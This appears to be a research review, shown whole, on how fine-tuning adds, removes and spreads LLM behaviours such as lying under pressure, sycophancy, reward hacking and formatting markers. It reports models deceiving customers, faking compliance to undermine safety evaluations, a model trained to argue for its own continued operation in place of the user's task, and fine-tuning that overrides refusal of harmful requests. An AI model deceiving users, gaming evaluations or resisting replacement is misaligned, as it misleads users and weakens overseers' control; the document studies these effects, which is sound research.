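Before fine-tuning, most assistants comply with harmful requests at a rate near zero, but their rate of deception is often higher. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested for lies by asking a model the same factual question in two ways. Neutral questions established what the model believed, and a second prompt pressured it to say something false, for example in a press statement. An answer that contradicted the model's belief counted as a lie, but an evasive answer did not.

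Ren and colleagues list lying rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lie less. To reach 90%, a behaviour that starts at 26.6% has to gain 3.2 in log-odds, compared with 8.0 for one that starts at 0.3%. Fine-tuning should therefore have to change a model much less to make lying under pressure routine than to make harmful compliance routine.

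A model may lie often before fine-tuning even if post-training discourages lying. The pressure prompts often make lying part of the task, and post-training also encourages models to follow instructions. These two effects may both be strong and partly cancel out. Ren and colleagues compared released models with each other rather than with their base versions, so prior pressure can't be calculated from their figures.

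Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured deception before and after RLHF in a simulated shop where the assistant knew more about the products than the customer did. They trained Llama-3-8b with feedback that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. After training, the assistant claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted in 84.5% of cases where it did not know, up from 20.9%, and in 67.9% of cases where it knew the product lacked the feature, up from 11.8%. These are increases of 3.0 and 2.8 in log-odds, so this form of RLHF strongly favoured deception.

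The model was small, and a developer that also rewarded honesty would probably get a different result. For example, OpenAI's training for beneficial traits improved a model's results on tests of deception.

### How little bad data makes a model less honest?

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed small amounts of bad data into ordinary fine-tuning data and then tested the models for honesty. They found that 1% bad data was enough to lower honesty by more than 20%. The bad data was wrong medical advice, not lies told under pressure, so the experiment measures dishonesty as a side effect rather than how models learn deception from examples of it.

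The headline result is that Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score on one part of the MASK test was a quarter lower than the untouched model's. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are less clear. The table gives its scores on three parts of the test, where higher is more honest.

| Fine-tuning data | Stating known facts | Disinformation | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 48.0 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary data only | 62.8 | 42.4 | 29.2 |
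| 1% wrong medical advice | 50.4 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| 10% wrong medical advice | 39.4 | 39.2 | 17.7 |
| 30% wrong medical advice | 35.8 | 28.8 | 21.9 |

Hu and colleagues describe an 8% decline for Llama when 1% of the training data was bad advice. On known facts, however, the full results show that this model scored slightly higher than the untouched model, though 12 points lower than the model trained only on ordinary data. On statistics, training on ordinary data alone lowered the score from 70.8 to 29.2, and adding 1% of bad advice made no further difference. Comparing this result only with the untouched model would wrongly attribute the entire drop to the bad advice.

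On a second benchmark, DeceptionBench, Llama's deception rate was 25.7% after ordinary training, 30.6% with 30% bad data and 26.7% with 50%. The test has about 180 questions, so these differences could easily be chance. The same caution applies to an experiment in which Llama learned from simulated therapy conversations. Its deception rate was 27.9% when every simulated user was well-meaning and 30.5% when a tenth of them approved of harmful advice, a difference of about five answers. When all of them approved of harmful advice, the rate was 36.5%.

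Training entirely on bad data had much larger effects. After fine-tuning on severely wrong legal advice, honesty on known facts was 11.7% in Llama and 16.8% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 52.6% and 65.7% after correct legal advice. The models failed this honesty test 83–88% of the time, close to the 80–92% that Qi and colleagues found for harmful compliance. The log-odds of dishonesty rose by only a little over 2, against 6.4 or more for harmful compliance, because dishonest answers were already common.

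### Is deception less strongly opposed?

Models probably take up lying under pressure more fully than harmful compliance. Such lying starts from a much higher rate, some forms of RLHF increase it, and training on wrong advice makes it more common even though the data contain no explicit instruction to lie. But no study has compared the two directly by training the same model on matched examples of each.

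It is also unclear whether the training in these experiments produced deception. A model fine-tuned on false legal advice may have learned only to make false statements, which an honesty test will often count as lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues similarly that supervised fine-tuning of model organisms shapes what they do and not what they believe, so training them to lie more may teach a simple reflex instead of a strategy for misleading someone. If a model readily learned the reflex, that would be weak evidence that it would readily learn the strategy.

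A model prone to one kind of deception may not be prone to another. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* gave more than 80 models a choice between refusing a harmful request, complying and faking compliance. Many faked it, but GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never did. The paper found no relationship between whether a model faked compliance and how often it lied on the MASK test. A model that readily learns to lie for an employer might therefore resist learning to deceive its own user, or the reverse.

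## Is sycophancy easier to add than to remove?

The evidence does not clearly show that a little more training strengthens sycophancy, or that removing it takes a lot of training. We would expect both if post-training favours sycophancy. OpenAI once made a model noticeably more sycophantic by accident, but researchers have nearly eliminated one form of sycophancy in a small model by training it on about 1,200 questions. It is harder to stop a model agreeing with users who are wrong without also stopping it agreeing with users who are right.

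The answer may also differ between kinds of sycophancy. Most attempts to remove it have targeted agreement with false claims on exam-style questions, whereas the best-known case of adding it involved flattery and emotional validation. There is much less evidence on a third kind, validating delusions.

### What the starting rate alone predicts

The model with one adjustable number, used earlier to predict learning speed, already implies an asymmetry. Under supervised fine-tuning, the training needed to raise a behaviour from odds o₀ to odds o₁ is

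training = ln(o₁/o₀) + o₁ − o₀

If a model gives way to users 70% of the time, raising that to 90% takes 8.0 units of training. Lowering it to 10% means raising the opposite behaviour, standing firm, from 30% to 90%, which takes 11.6 units. But if a model gives way only 17% of the time, reaching 10% takes less training (4.7 units) than reaching 90% (12.6 units).

Real models differ by about this much. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models dropped a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one. The average over four sets of questions was 70.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 17.1% for Qwen3-8B. Sycophancy should therefore be easier to add than to remove in the Llama model and harder in the Qwen model, even if earlier training affects only the starting rate.

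### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

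The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

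OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the user data and later called this the wrong decision.

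The incident shows that sycophancy can increase without anyone training a model on examples of it. It also shows that one reward in OpenAI's earlier training had been restraining the sycophancy that another encouraged. OpenAI didn't publish rates of sycophancy from before and after, so the size of the change is unknown. OpenAI fixed the problem by going back to an older model, so we can't tell from this incident how much training it would have taken to remove the sycophancy.

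### Adding sycophancy in experiments

Models can learn to agree with false claims from training examples in which they agree only with true ones. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on greatest common divisor problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The models then also confirmed wrong answers. The researchers excluded runs in which this fine-tuning did not produce sycophancy, so their results do not show how reliably it does so.

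Ma and colleagues saw a similar side effect when they used DPO to train models to correct a wrong answer after seeing evidence. On one set of questions, the rate at which Qwen3-8B gave way to unsupported pressure rose by 23.6 percentage points, from about 6% to about 30%. On another, Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose by 20.7 points, from about 44% to about 64%. The final rates are approximate because the starting rates come from a separate sample of questions. But the effect was inconsistent. On the questions where Qwen's rate rose most, Llama's fell by 26.4 points.

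Training models to be warm can also make them more sycophantic and less accurate, according to a 2026 study in *Nature* cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

### An attempt that seemed to fail

*Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming* reports that training a Qwen3 model on flattering answers had no measurable effect on its sycophancy. The researchers used DPO to train one version of the model on ordinary preference data, a second on pairs that favoured long answers, and a third on pairs in which the preferred answer contained added flattery. They trained the last two more aggressively, with four times the learning rate, twice the LoRA rank, an extra pass through the data and a weaker penalty for departing from the original model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average sycophancy score was 0.408 for the ordinary version, 0.409 for the long-answer version and 0.407 for the flattery version.

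A ceiling effect is the least likely explanation. These figures are scores rather than rates, and higher scores were possible. Pushing the ordinary model's activations in a sycophantic direction raised its score from 0.422 to 0.455, and the score was 0.631 when another intervention reduced its output to strings of punctuation.

A metric that gives broken text a higher sycophancy score than deliberate deference is unreliable. The test prompts were also unsuitable. They were requests for stories, for sentences built from given words and for help with general instructions, so most of them probably contained no opinion for the model to agree with.

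The training may also have failed. The version trained to write long answers averaged 3,480 characters, only 1% more than the ordinary version. A faulty sycophancy metric cannot explain such a small difference in length, although a limit on output length could.

On the paper's interpretation, the model had absorbed the sycophantic objective without showing it. The main evidence for this is that a simple classifier could tell the three versions apart almost perfectly from their activations at one layer. But the classifier could succeed if training had changed those activations in any consistent way, even one unrelated to sycophancy. A simpler explanation is that the metric, the training or both failed, so the null result is very weak evidence that sycophancy is hard to add.

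### Removing agreement with false claims

Consistency training teaches a model to answer a question the same way whether or not the user has suggested an answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had each model answer questions with no suggested answer, then fine-tuned it to give the same answers when the user said they preferred a wrong option. This version of the method is called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). For comparison, they used DPO to train the model to prefer the answer it gave without the suggestion over the one it gave with it. The table gives the share of test questions on which each model chose the user's wrong option.

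| Model | Before | After BCT | Change in log-odds | After DPO | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1% | 38.3% | −0.52 | 28.0% | −0.99 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6% | 20.0% | −0.52 | 28.1% | −0.07 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9% | 26.0% | −0.55 | 33.9% | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2% | 20.5% | −0.61 | 27.5% | −0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0% | 10.8% | −0.30 | 27.0% | +0.82 |

Some of these choices are ordinary mistakes. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of the plain questions wrong, so if its errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, it would pick the user's option about 13% of the time even without the suggestion. BCT therefore removed about a third of the agreement that the suggestion could have caused.

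Accuracy on plain questions changed by less than two percentage points after BCT. Fine-tuning Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4% and made it slightly more sycophantic.

DPO was meant to reduce Gemini's sycophancy but nearly doubled it. Ma and colleagues found something similar with Qwen3-8B, the least sycophantic of their four models. After they trained it to keep correct answers under pressure, it abandoned them more often on all four sets of questions, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. The same training reduced this behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B by 26 to 42 points. One possible reason is that both teams built their preference pairs from the model's own answers. If a model rarely abandons correct answers, the rejected answer in a pair will often be correct too, and training will steer the model away from it.

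Consistency training can also make an already very sycophantic model more so. When Africa and Mani applied BCT to the models they had made sycophantic, sycophancy rose by 10.0 points on average, and a variant that matches activations instead of answers raised it by 18.8. They explain that these models' answers to the plain prompts were often sycophantic already, so the training reinforced the sycophancy.

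In one comparison, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in models built on the base versions of Llama 3.1, but barely changed it (−0.2) in those built on the post-trained versions. This is the opposite of what we would expect if post-training simply favoured sycophancy. The researchers conclude that RLHF protected against this effect.

### When resistance becomes stubbornness

Users are often right, so a good fix for sycophancy should leave a model willing to accept correct suggestions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether four kinds of consistency training do this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. With 1,213 training questions, every method made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, and a reinforcement learning version eliminated nearly all of this behaviour in Llama.

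BCT reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. On questions a model got wrong unaided, the drop was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger when the suggestion was the right answer than when it was another wrong answer. A fifth of the training suggestions were correct, but BCT trained the model to give its own unaided answer, which often differed from them.

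The reductions also depended on where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. In training, it always came before the question. When it came at the very end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions, and BCT made Llama follow them more often than before.

Ma and colleagues found a similar drawback in conversations where the user pushes back. After training to resist pressure, Llama-3.1-8B gave way 32.9 points less often on a set of fact-checking questions, but it also corrected its mistakes 49 to 54 points less often when shown real evidence. Training on both skills together helped, but Llama still showed a trade-off on one of the four sets of questions, and Qwen3-8B did on three.

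*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in earlier fixes, which often made models reject users' correct claims and defend wrong answers. Its method instead rewards each reasoning step that makes the model more certain of the correct answer. The paper reports that this reduced sycophancy and preserved the models' general capabilities, though a capable model can still reject valid corrections.

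The trade-off may arise because a model uses much the same process to defer to a user as to learn from one. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that factual sycophancy is one case of a broader tendency to revise answers in response to anything in the prompt. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that even an objection without evidence can prompt a model to correct itself if the model has room to reason before answering. A test that counts every changed answer as sycophancy would miss this benefit.

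None of these methods directly tests whether training can remove flattery or the validation of delusions. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised training and system prompts that would steer the model away from sycophancy, but gave no results. In the helpful-only study, models still often validated delusions after character training. This kind of sycophancy may therefore be harder to remove, although the models' anti-refusal training may also have encouraged it.

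### Both directions in the same model

Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closest to a matched test. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge model favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps of GRPO against a grading rubric that emphasised it, and did the same with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. The trained models agreed inappropriately with users in 39.88% of cases on average under the emphasising rubrics, 36.93% under the opposing ones and 37.89% under a neutral baseline rubric.

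Sycophancy therefore ended 1.99 percentage points above the baseline in one case and 0.96 points below it in the other, or 0.08 and 0.04 in log-odds. This resembles the predicted asymmetry, but it depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline had been half a point higher, the two differences would have been nearly equal. With about 3,300 test prompts, the baseline's sampling error is about 1.6 points either way, though some of this error cancels in the comparison because every model answered the same prompts.

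The two kinds of rubric were not exact opposites either. Some of the emphasising rubrics rewarded agreement outright, while the opposing ones rewarded the reverse of a value such as supportiveness, not the correction of false claims. Across 20 randomly chosen values, the direction of the gap between paired rubrics varied.

A better test would use pairs of answers to the same false claim, one agreeing and one correcting. Researchers would train one copy of a model to prefer the agreeing answers and another to prefer the correcting ones, using prompts on which the original model agrees about half the time so that the starting rate favours neither direction. They would also need to test both copies on true claims, as Madl did. No study described here has run this test, so there is no good evidence yet that sycophancy is easier to add than to remove when starting rates are equal.

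## How far do behaviours spread to other subjects?

A model that learns a behaviour from medical questions may also show it on legal or financial ones. In experiments, sycophancy spread almost completely to new subjects, while unsafe advice spread only partly. A formatting marker learned on mathematics hardly spread until researchers added one sentence to the training answers. It then appeared almost everywhere.

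### One line for five models

Mukherjee and colleagues tested how far behaviours spread in five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Falcon Mamba. For the unsafe behaviour, they fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice about either medicine or extreme sports. One example was advice to a beginner skateboarder to start with big flights of stairs and skip the protective gear. They then tested each model on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY, social advice and whichever of medicine or extreme sports it had not been fine-tuned on.

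For sycophancy, the training answers endorsed a user's mistaken belief about law or medicine. In one example, the user thought a company should respond to a competitor's legal threat by sending the competitor all of the company's confidential information. The tests covered finance, security, sport and whichever of law or medicine the model had not been trained on.

The researchers varied the learning rate in every model, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². In the larger Qwen model they also varied the number of examples, the length of training, the batch size, the LoRA rank and the weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small). Each run gave one rate for the training subject and one for each of the others. With the rates converted to probits, the runs for a given pair of subjects fell close to a straight line:

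probit(rate on the other subject) = a + b · probit(rate on the training subject)

For each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main results, a single line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variance. For training on medicine and testing on DIY, it explained 97%.

Most training settings moved a model along this line without changing its slope, b, much. In the larger Qwen model, the slope for unsafe advice differed by at most 0.13, both between weight-decay settings and between LoRA and full fine-tuning. A lower learning rate or a shorter run reduced spread, but mainly because the model learned less of the behaviour.

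### What the slope means

If a is 0 and b is 1, the line is y = x, and the behaviour is as common on the other subject as on the training subject. A smaller b means each increase in the behaviour on the training subject brings a smaller increase on the other subject.

When a model was trained to give unsafe medical advice and tested on DIY questions, the slope was 0.63 if training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 if it changed only the last three. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 20% of DIY questions, and further training raises the medical rate to 90%, a gain of 1.28 probits. With a slope of 0.63, the DIY rate rises by 0.63 × 1.28 = 0.81 probits, from −0.84 to −0.03, which is a rate of 49%. With a slope of 0.37, it rises only to 36%.

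The simple model behind the probit scale, in which σ² is the variance in how strongly prompts resist a behaviour, suggests two reasons why a slope might be low. Suppose that a share λ of any increase in the disposition on the training subject carries over to the other subject. The slope is then

b = λ · √(1 + σ²_training) / √(1 + σ²_other)

A slope below 1 may therefore mean that the disposition carries over incompletely, or only that the prompts on the other subject are more varied. More varied prompts cannot explain why the slope was 0.63 for early-layer training and 0.37 for late-layer training, because the prompts were the same in both cases. If the simple model is right, late-layer training carried over about 59% as much of the disposition as early-layer training did.

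### Sycophancy and unsafe advice

Sycophancy rates were similar across subjects, close to the line y = x, whether training changed the first three layers or the last three. A model that agreed with 90% of mistaken beliefs about law would be expected to agree with about 90% of those about finance. Unsafe advice spread less between subjects, and its slope was lower with late-layer training than with early-layer training in all 10 pairs of subjects. In the larger Qwen model, the slope was also lower with late-layer training than with full fine-tuning in every pair, by a median of 0.28.

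| | Sycophancy | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of subjects | 8 | 10 |
| Median R² of lines fitted to one model | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Median R² when predicting a model left out of the fit | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Median error of those predictions, in percentage points | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| Slope when only late layers change | About the same | Lower in all 10 pairs |

To make the predictions in the table, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line to four of the models and used it to predict the fifth model's rates on the other subject. An R² of 1 means the predictions were perfect, 0 means they were no better than guessing the fifth model's average every time, and a negative value means they were worse than that. Seven of the 50 scores for unsafe advice were negative, compared with none of the 40 for sycophancy.

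The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours, although sycophancy's higher R² makes it look much more predictable. R² also depends on how much the rates vary between runs, so part of the gap in R² is probably because rates of unsafe advice on other subjects varied less.

OLMo 3 was the main exception to the shared line. Its slope for medical questions after training on extreme sports was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. The line fitted to those four also failed to predict OLMo's rates of unsafe cooking advice, with an R² of −6.81. R² is very sensitive to error here because those rates changed little between runs, but the predictions were still off by about 14 points.

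Layer depth also matters for harmless behaviour. The researchers trained the larger Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. Late-layer training again gave lower slopes. Post-training presumably does not oppose reading comprehension, so a low slope from late-layer training is not evidence that post-training opposes a behaviour. Sycophancy is the exception, since depth made almost no difference to it.

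Nobody yet knows why depth matters. Steering the model by adding an "unsafe" direction to its activations worked best in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. These results don't support one possible explanation, that the early layers hold whatever produces unsafe advice in general.

### A marker that stayed in mathematics

De la Fuente and Conmy used the typeset box around a final answer to measure how far a trained behaviour spreads. After training on 150 mathematics problems with boxed answers, Qwen3-4B boxed only 10.3% of its answers to questions on other subjects, such as gifts, food and technical help. They then added a sentence to the start of every training answer and left the rest of the text unchanged. The table shows how often the model boxed its answers outside mathematics.

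| Sentence at the start of each training answer | Boxed answers on other subjects |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| Various other neutral sentences | 21.5–24.7% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same statement, with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |

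The stated rule probably works because the model learns to write it on every subject and then keeps the rest of its reply consistent with it. Putting the rule at the start of a reply also made the model more likely to box its answer. But the rule does not have to come first. A slightly newer model still boxed 95.6% of its answers on other subjects when the rule's position varied from the first sentence to the fifth.

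The result for the irrelevant sentence is harder to explain, since a remark about a larger set of problems has nothing to do with boxes. De la Fuente and Conmy suggest that the sentence may make the model more likely to treat any question as a problem with a formatted answer, but they did not test this. Prior pressure cannot explain any of the differences in the table, because the behaviour and the original model were the same in every row.

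Earlier training may still explain why boxing spread so little from examples alone. The model had probably already linked the format to mathematics, where boxed answers are common, and 150 more problems did nothing to break that link. A word like "goblin" belongs to no particular subject, so it might spread further under the same training.

### Animal welfare and self-preservation

The same two researchers taught Qwen3.5-4B two richer behaviours, giving weight to animal suffering and arguing for its own continued operation. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote a set of answers, then rewrote them as a second set that made the reasons more explicit. A third set kept the recommendations but replaced those reasons with practical ones. For example, when a user asks whether to kill a harmless spider, all three answers recommend moving it outside, but the third mentions mess and cleaning up instead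 of what the spider might experience.

The animal-welfare training used 2,500 answers to everyday questions about subjects such as food, pets, pests and clothing. The 200 test prompts also included roleplay, creative writing and claims that shrimp feel no pain. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 5 for concern about animals. Models trained on either of the two sets of answers that gave welfare reasons scored higher than the original model and the model trained on answers that gave practical reasons.

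On coding and factual science questions, where animals were irrelevant, the model answered normally. Such a behaviour should appear only where it is relevant, so its average score across all subjects would be fairly low even if it had spread perfectly. A comparison with boxing or sycophancy would have to include only the prompts on which the behaviour makes sense.

The self-preservation experiment trained the model on single replies and tested it in whole conversations. The answers with the most explicit reasons again had the strongest effect. In one scenario, the model worked as a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that the university keep the model running. The third set of answers still argued for continued operation on practical grounds, so the experiment compares stronger and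 weaker cases for self-preservation and does not show what happens when the reasons are absent.

The results also depended on which model wrote the reasons. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 produced stronger behaviour than rewrites by Qwen3.5-4B itself, but they also lowered Qwen's accuracy more on a test of difficult science questions. This fits the earlier calculation that supervised fine-tuning changes a model less when the model already gives the training text a high probability.

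### New tasks and other behaviours

Changing only the subject is a fairly mild test of how far a behaviour spreads. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned models on misaligned answers from one combination and tested them on all twelve. Misalignment varied less between subjects than between tasks, and was usually highest on the task used in training.

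Some prompts also make misbehaviour easier than others. A model can give a plausible but harmful answer to a question about a risky investment, but it is hard to summarise a mathematics passage harmfully without writing nonsense. Mukherjee and colleagues changed the subject but kept the task much the same, so their results may overstate how far unsafe advice or sycophancy would spread in ordinary use.

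Fine-tuning can also change behaviours that the training data did not target. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 narrow datasets, then measured eight behaviours on prompts from other subjects. They expressed each change as a share of the largest change still possible. Sycophancy rose less than deception in every model, although in one model neither changed noticeably. In Llama 3.3 70B, sycophancy rose by an average of 13% of the possible increase, and deception by 45%.

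This is the opposite of what we would expect if post-training favours sycophancy and opposes deception. But deception already had a rate of 46–70% before fine-tuning, so a moderate gain in percentage points was a large share of the possible increase. The study also measured how training on one kind of bad behaviour affects others, and a single behaviour may not spread across subjects in the same way.

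### Does the order fit prior pressure?

Sycophancy, a favoured behaviour, spread further than unsafe advice, an opposed one, but boxing, a marker, seems to have spread least when learned from examples alone. In Mukherjee and colleagues' comparisons, models trained on bad medical advice gave unsafe answers to DIY questions 34 to 96 percentage points more often than models trained on good medical advice. Boxing appeared in only 10.3% of answers outside mathematics. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and amounts of data, but it does not support the simple prediction that markers spread less than favoured behaviours and more than opposed ones.

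The contrast between sycophancy and unsafe advice is also weak evidence about prior pressure. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily, but they did not test why or measure how far post-training had favoured either behaviour. Earlier training can also favour one form of sycophancy and discourage another. The experiments on the two behaviours differed in other ways that could matter, such as how similar the test questions were to the training questions.

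Five models shared roughly one line, which is evidence against prior pressure having a large effect on spread. Huang and Cai found that post-training made some models yield to users more and others less, so these five probably differ in prior pressure too. If spread depended on prior pressure, we would expect each model to have its own line. Prior pressure could still determine where on the line a model starts, and therefore how much training it needs, without affecting how far the behaviour spreads once the model has learned it.

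Askin and colleagues varied earlier training directly by pretraining a small model on artificial data. Each task had two coherent, harmless answers. After pretraining, they trained the model to give answer 1 everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give answer 2 on one task in one subject. On the hardest task, the resulting shift to answer 2 in other subjects was 20% as large as in the fine-tuning subject when answer 2 made up 32.5% of the pretraining data, and 37% as large when it made up all of it. On the easiest task, the same increase in answer 2's share made little difference.

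If training on answer 1 left all versions of the model with similar rates, it must have countered answer 2 most strongly in the version that had seen it most often. Yet on the hardest task, answer 2 spread furthest in that version. In this case, exposure to answer 2 during pretraining predicted its spread better than the strength of the later training against it.

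## How far do behaviours spread to other system prompts?

How far a behaviour spreads to other system prompts depends on both the behaviour and the prompt it was trained under. In the main comparison, a goblin marker almost never appeared outside its training prompt, while sycophancy and reward hacking often did. Both markers and realistic behaviours spread further when the training prompt leaves the model close to its default Assistant persona.

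### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a marker that spread by accident. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later traced much of this to the "Nerdy" personality, a system prompt that made the model a playful mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses.

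The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied it only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of these words rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it during training.

Whether this counts as wide spread depends on how we measure the increase. Suppose the rate rose from 0.4% to 4% under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.005% to 0.05% elsewhere. Both rates rose by about 2.3 in log-odds, so by that measure the behaviour spread completely. In percentage points, the rate rose 80 times as much under the Nerdy prompt as elsewhere.

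The habit of mentioning goblins probably spread through training data as well as through generalisation. OpenAI reuses model outputs as training data, and it found many mentions of goblins in the supervised data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI has since retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

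### The Persona Hierarchy Model

Zhao and colleagues propose that some behaviours spread beyond the system prompt used in training because the default persona influences the model under every system prompt, while any other role matters only under its own. Fine-tuning under a prompt close to the default would change the default persona, so the behaviour would spread, whereas fine-tuning under a prompt that sets up a very different role would mainly change that role.

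To test this, they taught Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B four behaviours: mentioning goblins, sycophancy, reward hacking and concise reasoning. They trained a separate model for each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", roles such as an angel or a merchant, and a string of random text. They then tested each model under all the prompts and calculated

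narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

The average leaves out prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour. High narrowness means the behaviour stayed confined to its training prompt. A value near zero means it spread fully to the other prompts, provided the model learned it at all.

They also measured how far each prompt moves the model from its default persona before any fine-tuning. They ran the original model on 10,000 web texts, once with the prompt and once without, and averaged its activations at the last input token in each case. The distance between the two averages is

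distance = 1 − cos(average with the prompt, average without it)

which they averaged over a band of middle layers. Prompts further from the default produced narrower behaviours. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. (The paper's abstract describes this as a correlation with similarity, but the measurements are of distance.) A correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variance. Zhao and colleagues say that distance can help rank prompts but cannot predict how far a particular behaviour will spread.

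### Different behaviours under the same prompts

The distance is a property of the prompt, so it can't explain why one behaviour spreads further than another when both are trained under the same prompt. The table gives averages over three training prompts.

| Behaviour | Rate under the training prompt | Rate under other prompts | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | 63.8% | 0.4% | 63.4 |
| Sycophancy | 67.1% | 46.1% | 21.0 |
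| Reward hacking | 78.0% | 27.0% | 51.0 |

Under a prompt taken from OpenAI's Nerdy personality, narrowness was 61.9 for goblins, 26.0 for sycophancy and 18.5 for reward hacking. The goblin marker was the narrowest in both comparisons, but sycophancy and reward hacking swapped places, so their ranking depends on the training prompt.

The gap between sycophancy and goblins fits the simple prediction that favoured behaviours spread further than neutral markers, but different starting rates could produce much of the same gap. Suppose the original model already confirmed 40% of users' wrong answers under every prompt. Training would then have added 27 points under the training prompt and 6 under the others, and narrowness could not have exceeded 27 points. For goblins, which start near zero, narrowness could have reached 64 points.

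The sycophancy test also differs from the goblin test because it requires the model to generalise even under the training prompt. In training, the user always proposed a correct solution to a greatest common divisor problem and the model praised it, but in testing the solution was wrong. The goblin test measures whether the model uses the same word it learned to use in training.

### Instructions that oppose the default

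Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a system prompt can override a behaviour that fine-tuning has made the default. Without a system prompt, their fine-tuned Qwen3-4B accepted 100% of harmful requests, up from 0% before fine-tuning. With a safety prompt telling it to refuse such requests, it accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none.

Conversely, the original model still refused 23.9% of them under the prompt that told it to accept everything. In both cases, the model followed its default instead of the instruction about a quarter of the time. The model answered in a single word here, but the helpful-only models described earlier also gave full answers to harmful requests when their system prompts told them to refuse.

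### Bringing a prompt closer to the default

A correlation between distance and narrowness could have another cause. For example, an unusual prompt may be easier for the model to connect with a behaviour. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept the prompts the same and changed the model's earlier training.

In one experiment, a model was taught a behaviour without a system prompt, then trained further under a system prompt. When both stages taught it to mention goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8. Part of this drop was carry-over from the first stage, after which the model already mentioned goblins in 46.4% of its replies under other prompts. But the second stage raised that rate to 68.0%, whereas the same training on a fresh model had produced a rate of only 0.4%.

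Teaching a model the harmless goblin marker first also made sycophancy, a more realistic behaviour, spread further when the model learned it later. The narrowness of the sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4. The size of such effects varied between pairs of behaviours.

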